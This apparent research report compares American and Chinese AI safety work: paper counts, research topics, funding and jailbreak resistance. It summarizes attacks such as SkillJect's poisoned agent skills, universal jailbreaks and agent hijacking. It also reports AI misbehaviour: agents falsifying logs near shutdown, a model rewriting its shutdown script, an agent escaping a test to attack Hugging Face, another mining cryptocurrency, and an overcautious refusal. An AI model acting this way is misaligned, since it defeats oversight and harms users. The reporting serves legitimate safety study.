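American safety papers have about a third more citations on average than Chinese ones, 48.1 compared with 35.5. As a measure of quality or influence, this comparison is unfair to China because its papers are newer and have had less time to collect citations. On the steady-growth estimate, about 55% of the Chinese papers date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 40% of the American ones.

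ETO's other citation measure mostly avoids this problem. It takes the most cited 10% of safety papers from each year separately, so a 2024 paper is compared only with others from 2024. The United States has 1,643 papers in this group and China has 916, mostly because the United States published more safety papers. The two countries' papers reached the top 10% at nearly the same rate, about 13.9% for American papers and 13.5% for Chinese ones.

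US papers in the most cited group average 235 citations each, compared with 172 for China's, and part of that difference may again be due to age. Tsinghua University in Beijing has more papers in the group than any other institution, 145 compared with 126 for Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, but Carnegie Mellon's average 366 citations and Tsinghua's 163. Averages like these can depend on a handful of papers. A single paper with 10,000 citations would add about 79 to Carnegie Mellon's average.

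Whole counting affects these figures too, since a widely cited paper by a joint team counts in full for both countries. A citation shows only that another researcher mentioned the work. Researchers cite papers they disagree with, and they often cite surveys and sets of test questions for convenience, whether or not those papers have made any AI system safer.

### How much of each country's AI research is about safety

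The activity index corrects for the size of a country's AI research. It divides the country's share of safety papers by its share of all AI papers, so an average amount of attention to safety gives a score of 1. With the totals on ETO's page for AI as a whole, the results are

United States: 21% / 14% = 1.5

China: 12% / 25% = 0.48

About 4.5% of American AI papers are about safety, three times the Chinese share of about 1.5%. The difference is a little smaller among highly cited papers. The United States has 30% of the most cited safety papers and 24% of the most cited AI papers, for an index of 1.25, while China's index is still 0.48.

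ETO misses papers in Chinese, but it misses them in every subject, and China's share of all AI papers is still 25%. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts China's share of research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating machines, at 19%, slightly ahead of the United States at 18%. The missing papers would explain China's low index only if Chinese researchers were much more likely to write in Chinese about safety than about other AI subjects. That's possible for work on domestic rules and content controls, but less likely for technical work aimed at international conferences.

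The more important objection is that the index's denominator includes a lot of applied work from China. State Grid Corporation of China, the national electricity company, published 1,834 AI papers in the period, more than Baidu or Meta. Every paper on forecasting electricity demand lowers China's activity index, although it has no bearing on how carefully Chinese developers treat their most capable models. The index is therefore a poor measure of priorities among frontier developers, though it fairly measures how a whole research system divides its effort.

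The share of AI papers that are about safety also varies widely between Chinese institutions. At Tsinghua, it was about 4.1% (588 of 14,290 papers), close to the American average. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which publishes more AI papers than any other institution in the world, it was 1.9%.

China's annual output of AI papers grew 2.2-fold between 2019 and 2024, while its output of safety papers grew 4.65-fold, so the proportion about safety roughly doubled. In the United States, the proportion rose by about a quarter. More AI research in general and a greater interest in safety within it contributed about equally to China's rapid growth in safety papers.

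Older figures seem to show the same trend but are too coarse to confirm it. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported from ETO data that 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones were about safety between 2017 and 2021. That is a ratio of five to one, compared with three to one today, but both percentages are rounded. The American share could have been anywhere from 4.5% to 5.5% and the Chinese share from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the earlier ratio could have been as low as 3 or as high as 11.

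### How the definition changes the lead

China leads the United States slightly in the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which attributes 9,521 safety papers to China and 9,319 to the United States. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance produced the index with a center at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team searched a computer science bibliography using keywords based on the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, and used the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to identify relevant papers.

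The two counts may differ because they define safety research differently. Privacy and data security is one of the largest categories in the index, whereas ETO excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. If Chinese researchers write an unusually large share of the privacy papers, including them would remove much of the American lead. The counts also use different databases and cover different years, so privacy may not be the whole explanation. Bias by the Chinese institute is less likely, because the rest of its index shows little sign of favoring China. It ranks the United States first in overall readiness for AI safety, Britain second and China third.

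Research on bias, by contrast, raises the American total, because ETO counts work on unwanted bias as safety. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of who publishes on bias in AI, found 389 papers with American authors, 79 with British authors and only 60 with Chinese authors. China's share of general work on fairness was especially small, at 1.5%. Many people who worry about catastrophic risks would leave research on bias out of a count of safety papers.

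| Count | What it covers | US papers | Chinese papers | American papers per Chinese paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whose fairness?* | Bias in AI | 389 | 60 | 6.5 |
| Emerging Technology Observatory, 2019–2024 | Safety, broadly defined, including bias but little privacy | 11,829 | 6,772 | 1.75 |
| The same, estimated for 2024 alone | As above | 2,500 | 2,130 | 1.2 |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | Safety, including privacy and data security | 9,319 | 9,521 | 0.98 |

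Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also counts papers by country, but its category is "responsible AI", which covers safety, privacy, fairness, and even the energy and water that AI systems use. This is too broad to settle a question about serious harm.

### Papers on frontier models

Concordia AI's count is much narrower than any of these. Its researchers select papers by hand instead of training a classifier. Under the rules in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a paper must study a frontier model and have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. The second requirement is stricter than ETO's, which is one author at a Chinese institution. Concordia AI counts models for scientific research as frontier models because some could help people design dangerous chemicals or organisms.

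Concordia AI then sorts the papers by subject, accepting work on alignment, resistance to attack, detecting dangerous abilities, explaining what happens inside a model, and wider risks such as cyberattacks. It excludes military AI and the protection of data, model weights and buildings from intruders, which Chinese writers would also call *anquan*. The rules also exclude many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. Concordia AI accepted that loss to have a clearly defined set of papers it could be confident about.

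An average of 6 papers a month met these conditions between April and October 2023, rising to nearly 15 a month over the next six months. By the middle of 2026 the average had reached 50 to 60 a month, as Cognitive Revolution reported from Concordia AI's database.

At 15 papers a month, China would have produced about 180 in a year. ETO's figures imply a Chinese total of about 2,100 for 2024, more than ten times as many. Most of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research would therefore fall outside Concordia AI's definition, and the same is probably true of American research.

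The ninefold growth also calls for caution, because Concordia AI includes only papers on frontier systems, and researchers of all kinds have moved to large language models, the type of model behind chatbots. ETO found that the annual number of English-language papers on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. A team that used to test how a small image classifier handles malicious inputs would have entered Concordia AI's count only when it began running the same kind of test on chatbots. Some of the increase therefore comes from existing safety researchers switching to newer models. That shift is still useful, since the newer models could do the most damage, but it doesn't mean that nine times as many people are working on safety.

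No American count using the same rules appears to exist. Labenz of Cognitive Revolution guesses that English-speaking countries together produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. He concludes that their output and China's differ by a multiple, not by orders of magnitude. That seems reasonable, but his range is wide enough to allow for either equal output or a lead of five to one. It also includes Britain, Canada and Australia, which have many safety researchers, so the figure for the United States alone must be lower.

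ETO could fill this gap by counting the papers it already labels as both safety and large language model research. This would give figures for the two countries under a definition much closer to Concordia AI's. The classifier's errors and the gaps in Chinese coverage would still affect the counts. Someone would also need to check a sample by hand, because a paper on a chatbot's gender bias and a paper on whether the chatbot can help someone build a weapon would both get these labels.

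## What safety researchers in each country study, and who employs and funds them

Chinese and American safety researchers study many of the same problems, but they tend to work for different kinds of employers. Most of the main Chinese groups are at universities, and one state-backed laboratory contributed to about a tenth of the papers. American researchers also work at universities, but many of the best known are at AI companies or donor-funded nonprofits. These employers differ in which models they let researchers experiment on and in how much they publish.

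### The mix of subjects

Concordia AI's surveys of Chinese work on frontier models cover subjects including alignment, evaluations, robustness and interpretability. Robustness includes resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Interpretability researchers look inside a model for the causes of its behavior.

In May 2024, Concordia AI judged that China's research on robustness was strong but its interpretability research on frontier models was more limited. Chinese alignment researchers had moved from refining the standard method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to studying questions such as how several models behave together. Evaluators had once concentrated on toxic language, bias and forbidden content, but had begun testing for power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse.

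By 2026, agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, had become a major subject. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread so quickly in China early that year that the cybersecurity authorities issued warnings. AI Safety in China lists some of the technical responses: Tsinghua University and the payments company Ant Group proposed a security framework, the Beijing AI Safety Institute built an auditing tool, and a team from CAICT and two universities disclosed and patched a flaw.

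The same newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* highlights 12 recent technical papers. Five are about agents. Three others deal with models that lose their safeguards when someone trains them further, a natural worry in China, where companies publish so many models' weights. Two involve Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on the internal workings of models and on scientific misuse. The editors chose these papers from a much larger number, so the proportions are only a rough indication of what researchers in China study.

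No American breakdown uses the same categories, but the specialties of well-known groups give some idea of the mix. METR measures how well AI systems can act on their own. Redwood Research works on AI control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Palisade Research tests whether models resist being shut down, and Anthropic studies the inner workings of its Claude models. Much of this research starts from the possibility that a model is working against its developer, as Chinese research now often does too.

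### Some Chinese papers

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile, tests whether an agent will break ethical rules to finish a job. The researchers put 10 frontier models into dilemmas in which only a malicious action would complete the task. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some falsified logs and hid errors when they seemed about to be shut down, and others bent the rules for their user. Models with stronger reasoning misbehaved just as much, but deceived less and broke rules more openly, with a justification.

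The 65% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because an agent in these scenarios cannot succeed honestly. Critics made a similar objection to Anthropic's 2025 experiments in which models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The comparison between weaker and stronger reasoners is more informative, since both faced the same dilemmas.

A Fudan University team under Yang Min, the dean of computer science, studied how to build environments for testing AI agents. Hand-built environments are reliable but slow to make. A language model can simulate one in moments, but it may still show a file that the agent deleted two steps earlier. In *AutoControl Arena*, the team runs files, databases and tools as real Python code and uses a language model only for dialogue and other flexible content. Weaker agents in these tests caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised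 harmful actions as legitimate work. If that pattern holds elsewhere, tests that count only obvious harm will make stronger models look safer than they are.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *AgentDoG* is a monitor that flags unsafe behavior by AI agents and explains where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what damage could follow. The laboratory reports that AgentDoG diagnoses failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The laboratory also wrote ATBench, a test of 500 agent interactions involving about 1,575 tools, to go with the monitor. A result on a test it did not write would be more convincing, but anyone can check the claim because the models are free to download.

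Other teams study attacks on agents and recovery from failures. *SkillJect* poisons "skills", the packages of instructions and code that coding agents load to learn a new task. It hides malicious code in a helper script and adds harmless-looking instructions that lead the agent to run it. The attack worked 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for inserting a malicious instruction directly. *AIR*, from Tianjin University, deals with failures that prevention misses. It detects an incident while the agent is running, guides the agent in containing and repairing it, and writes a new rule to block similar failures. The team reports success rates above 90% at each stage.

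*DeceptionBench* (2025) tests when models deceive people in everyday settings, using 150 scenarios in five areas, including healthcare and education. It compares how models behave with no incentive, with a reward and under pressure. Some conversations continue over several turns so that the model reacts to feedback. Rewards and pressure made deception worse.

Interpretability research has grown since 2024, when it was the weak spot. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (2026) starts from the gap between what a model says about moral questions and how it represents them internally. A model with this gap could answer familiar questions acceptably and still go wrong in rare situations its training never covered. *SafeSeek* (2026) looks for a general way to locate safety circuits, the parts of a network that produce safe behavior such as refusals.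 If a model's weights are open, a developer could use this knowledge to reinforce those circuits, but an attacker could also use it to remove them.

### Who borrows from whom

Labenz of Cognitive Revolution pairs many Chinese papers with Western ones. He matches DeceptionBench with Apollo Research's work on deception, and a 2025 Chinese paper on models that behave better when they detect that they are being tested with similar work at Anthropic. These resemblances don't prove borrowing, since two groups can arrive at the same question independently. The clearest case of borrowing is *R²AI* (2025), from Zhou Bowen's team at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its opening paragraph cites the Guaranteed Safe AI agenda, a Western program for giving AI systems provable safety guarantees.

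The most striking pair concerns dangerous knowledge. Many large models are a "mixture of experts", in which only some parts work on any given request. A speaker at an event alongside the July 2026 Shanghai conference proposed confining hazardous abilities to certain experts, which a developer could then switch off or remove. That same month, the American companies AE Studio and Anthropic published GRAM, a method with a similar aim. The timing makes direct copying unlikely, though both could have drawn on the 2024 paper *Gradient Routing*.

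The tools Chinese researchers use also show Western influence. OpenCompass, Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluation platform, includes the Western benchmarks TruthfulQA and Adversarial GLUE, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS. Some versions of AgentDoG are adapted from Meta's Llama. Labenz also says that a large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American safety discussions and files a daily report.

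He found much less attention going the other way, but there is some. In October 2026, Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). American researchers also rely on Chinese models for their experiments. The 2025 experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, used Alibaba's Qwen as well as OpenAI's models. Chinese companies therefore contribute to Western safety research when they publish weights, even if they do no safety research themselves.

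In his newsletter, Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark highlighted a Shanghai AI Laboratory study of about 20 models and concluded that China cares about the same safety risks as the West. Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26* objects that a substantial part of the official tests for Chinese models checks for conformity with the Party's definition of safety. Both points can be true, because Clark was writing about what scientists choose to study and the objection is about what regulators require.

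### The 45-degree line in practice

Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line is the best-known Chinese contribution to the discussion of AI safety and capability. On a graph of safety against capability, a model below the line is more capable than it is safe. Labenz found that Chinese models are visibly below the line and that people in the field mostly don't dispute this.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has used the idea in at least two ways. One is to train models for safety and ability together. For *SafeWork-R1* (2025), researchers further trained a finished Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, using automatic graders that scored its answers for both safety and correctness. They reported an average improvement of about 47% on safety benchmarks with no loss of general ability. This is useful evidence that a model can be made safer without performing worse, at least on those tests. But without a common scale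 for safety and capability, researchers can't tell from this result whether the model has reached the line.

The laboratory also used the idea in the study that Clark described, where it set two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. A developer can check a model against these lines without deciding how much safety equals a given amount of capability. But someone still has to choose where each line goes, and the 45-degree rule doesn't help with that.

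Requiring safety to rise in proportion to capability could also be too lenient. If a model's potential for harm grows faster than its capability, safety that only keeps pace with capability will fall further behind the potential harm. A developer whose model's safety lags its capability could in principle close the gap by holding back capability, but the laboratory's published work is mostly about raising safety. That focus fits the laboratory's primary aim, which according to IAPS is to support China's AI industry. Zhou's ideas may spread beyond the laboratory, since he has chaired TC260's AI safety working group since March 2026.

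### Universities, companies and nonprofits

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI's 2026 survey identified 28 key Chinese groups working on frontier AI safety, 20 of them at universities, and that Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

Chinese companies mostly appear as partners in published safety research. Tencent worked with Tsinghua on risks that arise during training, and ByteDance worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory on a test of models' safety in scientific fields. The companies' own safety teams seem to be small. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that each of the main companies has only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. They run a Chinese safety community and have talked to employees, but they were also looking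 for donations and partners, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage of staff.

Department names are a poor guide to how many people work on safety. In August 2026, ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, on a par with the one that builds its models. But TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes its work as mainly finding, generating and cleaning training data, so counting the whole department as safety staff would greatly overstate ByteDance's safety effort.

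China has no counterpart to the American safety nonprofits. Labenz traces nearly the whole Western field to small groups that persuaded a wealthy donor to support an unpopular idea for years. American universities took up the subject later. In China, it moved into universities sooner, and the researchers there have ordinary academic careers. One professor who had published widely on AI safety told Labenz that colleagues didn't compare estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch, and was curious whether Americans did.

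Where researchers work affects what they study. A university group can study the internals of an open-weight model or query a closed one, but it usually can't retrain a frontier model or observe how millions of customers use it. These limits favor work on benchmarks, attacks and small-scale defenses. AgentDoG's versions, for example, have 4 to 8 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the largest Chinese models. Researchers inside a frontier company can experiment on its best model before release, but the company can decide what they publish. A nonprofit has more freedom to criticize, but it depends on donors for continued funding and on companies for access.

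In July 2026, Tsinghua's College of AI in Beijing launched an AI safety hub that is trying to bring some of the nonprofit model into a university. Its founding board includes a European professor who was moving to the city. Speakers at the launch said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, which give safety researchers from different organizations a shared place to work. They counted about 16 such hubs worldwide. The hub plans to send students abroad and host residents from other countries. Slides at the launch listed METR, Redwood Research, Palisade Research, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute as inspiration. Labenz, who attended, could find no report of the launch in English.

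### Where the money comes from

American safety nonprofits get much of their money from a few foundations. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, said it planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. In 2023, the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, announced $10.9 million in grants for safe AI systems, in a program that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. AI companies may well spend more than either the foundations or the government, but they don't publish safety budgets that outsiders could check, and salaries for work on monitoring or refusals could count as either safety or product development.

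Funding totals in China are even harder to establish. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". He blames scarce philanthropy and rules that favor established institutions. Commercial testing firms can earn income, but only from work that customers will pay for.

Donations in China came to an estimated 151 billion yuan in 2023, with about three quarters from companies, EconoTimes reports. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, or roughly $2 billion, but nobody has separated out the amount that went to AI safety. If safety got 1% of the research donations, it would have received about $20 million, a substantial sum for a field with 28 key groups, but it could also have received almost nothing.

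American donors can't easily fill the gap. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account. Universities are obvious partners, which gives them another advantage over independent groups.

Corvino's remark applies only to independent researchers. The state pays for much of Chinese safety research indirectly, through university salaries, grants and the budget of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Comparing donations alone would therefore greatly understate how much safety research China does.

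### What companies don't publish

The difference in employers also distorts the paper counts. Suppose, as a made-up example, that two countries each complete 100 safety projects a year. Companies do 60 of the projects in the first country and 10 in the second, and universities do the rest. If companies write up 30% of their projects and universities 90%, the first country publishes 54 papers and the second publishes 84, over 50% more for the same amount of work. Actual paper counts have this bias if American companies do more safety work than Chinese ones and publish a smaller share of it than universities do.

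Published papers probably underrepresent monitoring and safeguards on products in use, where a safety team has its most direct effect. Companies have good reason not to disclose how they detect misuse, because a full description would help people evade detection. They may also want to protect training methods from competitors.

Chinese companies disclose little even about finished models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results by launch. This is strong evidence of secrecy but much weaker evidence that the companies neglect safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) adds that companies may have tested other models privately. The count also gives an obsolete model the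 same weight as a flagship.

Outsiders have seen some of the hidden work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without really doing the task. CMLKevin and Sun report that two thirds of the practice environments Xiaomi released for one of its models leaked information through the code's change history. Employees told them that Chinese developers put too few people on such problems because project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities. But some companies are addressing reward hacking. In October 2026, AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing it in agents.

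Counting all the unpublished work would probably favor the United States if AI safety means preventing serious harm, since its leading companies have larger safety efforts and stronger models to study. The result is less clear for *anquan* as a whole, because Chinese companies also do a great deal of unpublished work to make their services comply with content rules.

### Joint papers

The United States and China have long been each other's main partners in AI research. Stanford's 2023 AI Index found that the number of AI papers written jointly by researchers in the two countries had roughly quadrupled since 2010 and was 2.5 times the number for the next pair, Britain and China. But in 2021 the number rose by only 2.1%, the smallest annual increase in the period.

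More recent figures from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, show little change. Wired magazine found that 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 in 2025 had authors from institutions in both countries. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. NeurIPS accepts only some of the papers submitted to it, so a decline in less prominent research might not appear in these figures.

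It is still unclear whether safety researchers in China and the United States collaborate with each other more than other AI researchers do. The Emerging Technology Observatory's data could help answer this. Analysts could divide the number of US-China joint papers by the number of papers with an author from either country, both for safety and for AI as a whole, and compare the two rates. The rate for safety could plausibly be higher, because work on making models refuse harmful requests has less commercial value than work on making them more capable, so institutions may be more willing to share it. It could also be lower, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a network produces knowledge that governments want to keep from a rival.

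## How well each country's models are safeguarded

Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest safeguards in most independent tests, which gives the United States a lead over China in protection against misuse. Without those two companies, the American lead looks much smaller and may not exist. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

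Safety research protects the public only if companies use it in their products. A country's researchers could publish many papers on making models refuse harmful requests while its companies sell models that rarely refuse them.

### How testers score safeguards

The simplest score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so a good test also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, measures both how often models answer harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Adam Gleave, who heads the American safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an overcautious response in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. He asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and it treated this as a risky biology question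 and passed him to a weaker model.

Refusal rates for plainly worded requests are a poor measure of how well a model resists a determined attacker. Testers therefore repeat the requests with jailbreaks and count how many the model still refuses, or estimate what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably. For agents, they also measure resistance to hijacking, in which an outsider's instructions divert the agent from its user's task.

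Testing for loss of control requires a different method, because a model may act harmfully without anyone asking it to. Testers put the model in a situation such as an impending shutdown and record what it does. The results are harder to trust because a model that detects the test may behave differently in real use.

A risk index combines capability with safety. A simple version would be

risk = capability × (1 − safety)

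with both scores between 0 and 1. A strong, well-protected model with a capability of 0.8 and a safety score of 0.9 has a risk of 0.08. A weaker model with a capability of 0.4 and a safety score of 0.7 has a risk of 0.12, so it is the more dangerous of the two. An index like this can rise even when safeguards improve, if capability grows fast enough.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares American and Chinese models on the same tests. It covers 47 models and five risk areas: cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score, which Concordia AI combines into a risk index.

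*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarizes the first report, which came out in 2025 and covered 15 developers and four areas of risk. Over the previous year, the highest risk index had risen by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyber offense, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. Models that reason at length before answering were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, so they made up most of the riskiest group.

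Risk varied among companies within each country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk in every area. For models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, risk in the three misuse areas peaked early and then declined. Risk rose steeply in biology for Tencent's Hunyuan models and in loss of control for Grok, from the American company xAI.

Most models from either country refused too few harmful requests. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40% of the models refused more than four fifths of the requests, but on another set only 15% did. Relying on any single refusal rate is therefore risky, since two tests of the same subject can give very different results. On a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

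In May 2026, AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers can train a model to refuse recognizable types of requests more reliably than they can train it to behave well in situations nobody foresaw. Customers and regulators are also more likely to notice a harmful answer than a tendency to resist shutdown.

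By August, the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed an important threshold. This is consistent with the progress on misuse, because more capable models can cause more harm when their safeguards fail. But Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so new tests or a new scale could account for part of the increase. Running the old tests on the new models would show how much.

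### What the American government's tests found

CAISI published its first evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. These figures come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in which the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, says that "American AI dominates".

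The political framing is a reason for some caution, but it can't explain a gap of that size. The choice of American models matters more, because CAISI used three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but none from Google, Meta or xAI. Its results therefore show only that DeepSeek was far behind the two American companies with the best safeguards.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in some respects in July 2026. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded against it, and CAISI judged it potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. However, it helped agents develop working cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. Since GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models come from different companies, the better results don't prove that Chinese safeguards in general improved in those ten months.

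Moonshot's Kimi K3 was no better protected on cyber tasks. In joint tests that month, UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. These tests can't show which country's products would have refused, because the American models ran without their outer safeguards.

### Whether the American lead belongs to two companies

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four American models under identical conditions for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost an attacker more than $14,000. Finding one cost less than $300 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and for Google's Gemini 3.1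 Pro.

FAR.AI deliberately made the test easy for the models. It used about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks and didn't adapt them to each model's replies, which a skilled attacker would do. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break the OpenAI and Anthropic models within weeks. The dollar figures also assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

The leaderboard includes no Chinese models because FAR.AI hasn't yet settled on a fair standard for open-weight models. But Gleave says his team tries to break each leading open-weight model when it comes out, and a few hours have always been enough. That suggests Chinese open-weight models have much weaker safeguards than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They are harder to compare with Grok and Gemini, because hours of expert work don't convert directly into dollars of computing costs.

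The grades in the table come from the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for strong action on AI risk. The index grades companies from both countries on their policies and disclosures as well as their models, so it measures safeguards only indirectly.

| Company | Country | Cost of a universal jailbreak (FAR.AI, July 2026) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute, December 2025) |
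|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | None found; over $14,000 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | None found; over $14,000 | C+ |
| Google | United States | Under $300 | C |
| xAI | United States | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyber alone | D |
| Meta | United States | Not tested | D |
| Z.ai | China | Not tested | D |
| DeepSeek | China | Not tested | D |
| Alibaba | China | Not tested | D− |

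Google's grade is well above those of the Chinese companies, but its result in the jailbreak tests is closer to xAI's than to OpenAI's. xAI and Meta received about the same grades as the Chinese companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI didn't respond to the institute's questionnaire for its next index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Commercial tests show a less clear pattern. In the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which the security company F5 updates regularly, Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest security score, 98 out of 100, and xAI's Grok 4.7 is third with 93. In May 2026, F5 gave three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models 73 to 78 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only 65. Anthropic leads both F5's and FAR.AI's rankings, but OpenAI's position depends heavily on the test and the model version.

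Chinese companies also differ greatly from one another. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that in tests by the company Holistic AI, MiniMax M2, Claude 4.5 and GPT-4.5 each gave safe responses more than 99% of the time, compared with 94% for DeepSeek's model and 81% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. These models are now old, and the test can't distinguish between the best ones because three scored above 99%. But the results do show that a Chinese company could match the American leaders on at least one measure.

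Anthropic and OpenAI seem to account for most of the American advantage. The best evidence is Concordia AI's 2025 jailbreak test, which used the same attacks on all the companies' models and found that only those two companies reliably scored above 80. The other companies don't rank consistently by country.

Unlike a company that publishes its weights, Google and xAI can improve the safeguards on a model already in use. FAR.AI found that known defenses exist for every weakness it exploited. It also found that both companies' models resisted misuse much better in biology than in chemistry, so the companies seem able to safeguard against misuse in a subject when they prioritize it.

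A company can have strong safeguards against misuse by customers and still fail to control its own agents. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, whose chief executive described the attack to the UN Security Council. OpenAI had removed the model's cyber safeguards for the test, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. In China, an experimental Alibaba agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency and tried to rent servers elsewhere. Gleave considers ROME arguably the more frightening case, because it looked like an attempt to acquire resources rather than to cheat on a test.

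### Safeguards on models that anyone can download

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this loss of control as permanent. The American approach relies on developers keeping control of their models. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) argues that the popularity of Chinese models exposes the limits of this approach.

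A test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much protection can come from the company's servers rather than the model itself. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, but Concordia AI designed and ran it, and DeepSeek had no power to change the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version with and without guardrails, the filters a company adds to its online service. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails raised its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest improvement in biology.

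Guardrails also affected a test of loss of control. The version without them, which is what people get when they download the weights, rewrote a shutdown script to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% for the version with them. Concordia AI warns that the model often recognized well-known shutdown tests as tests, so these rates are a poor forecast of ordinary behavior.

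The model's limited abilities offset some of this risk. Its dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas, and it couldn't carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target by itself. It was also safer than the version DeepSeek released in April.

Z.ai tried to reduce the risk of open weights by delaying their release. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen the model with selected security partners, then published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic instead have a lasting restriction, requiring organizations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according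 to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Two weeks can help defenders find and fix some flaws before attackers have the same tool, but hospitals and small companies can take months to install fixes. Once Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it had no more control over the model than it would have had without the delay.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model itself less useful to attackers. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

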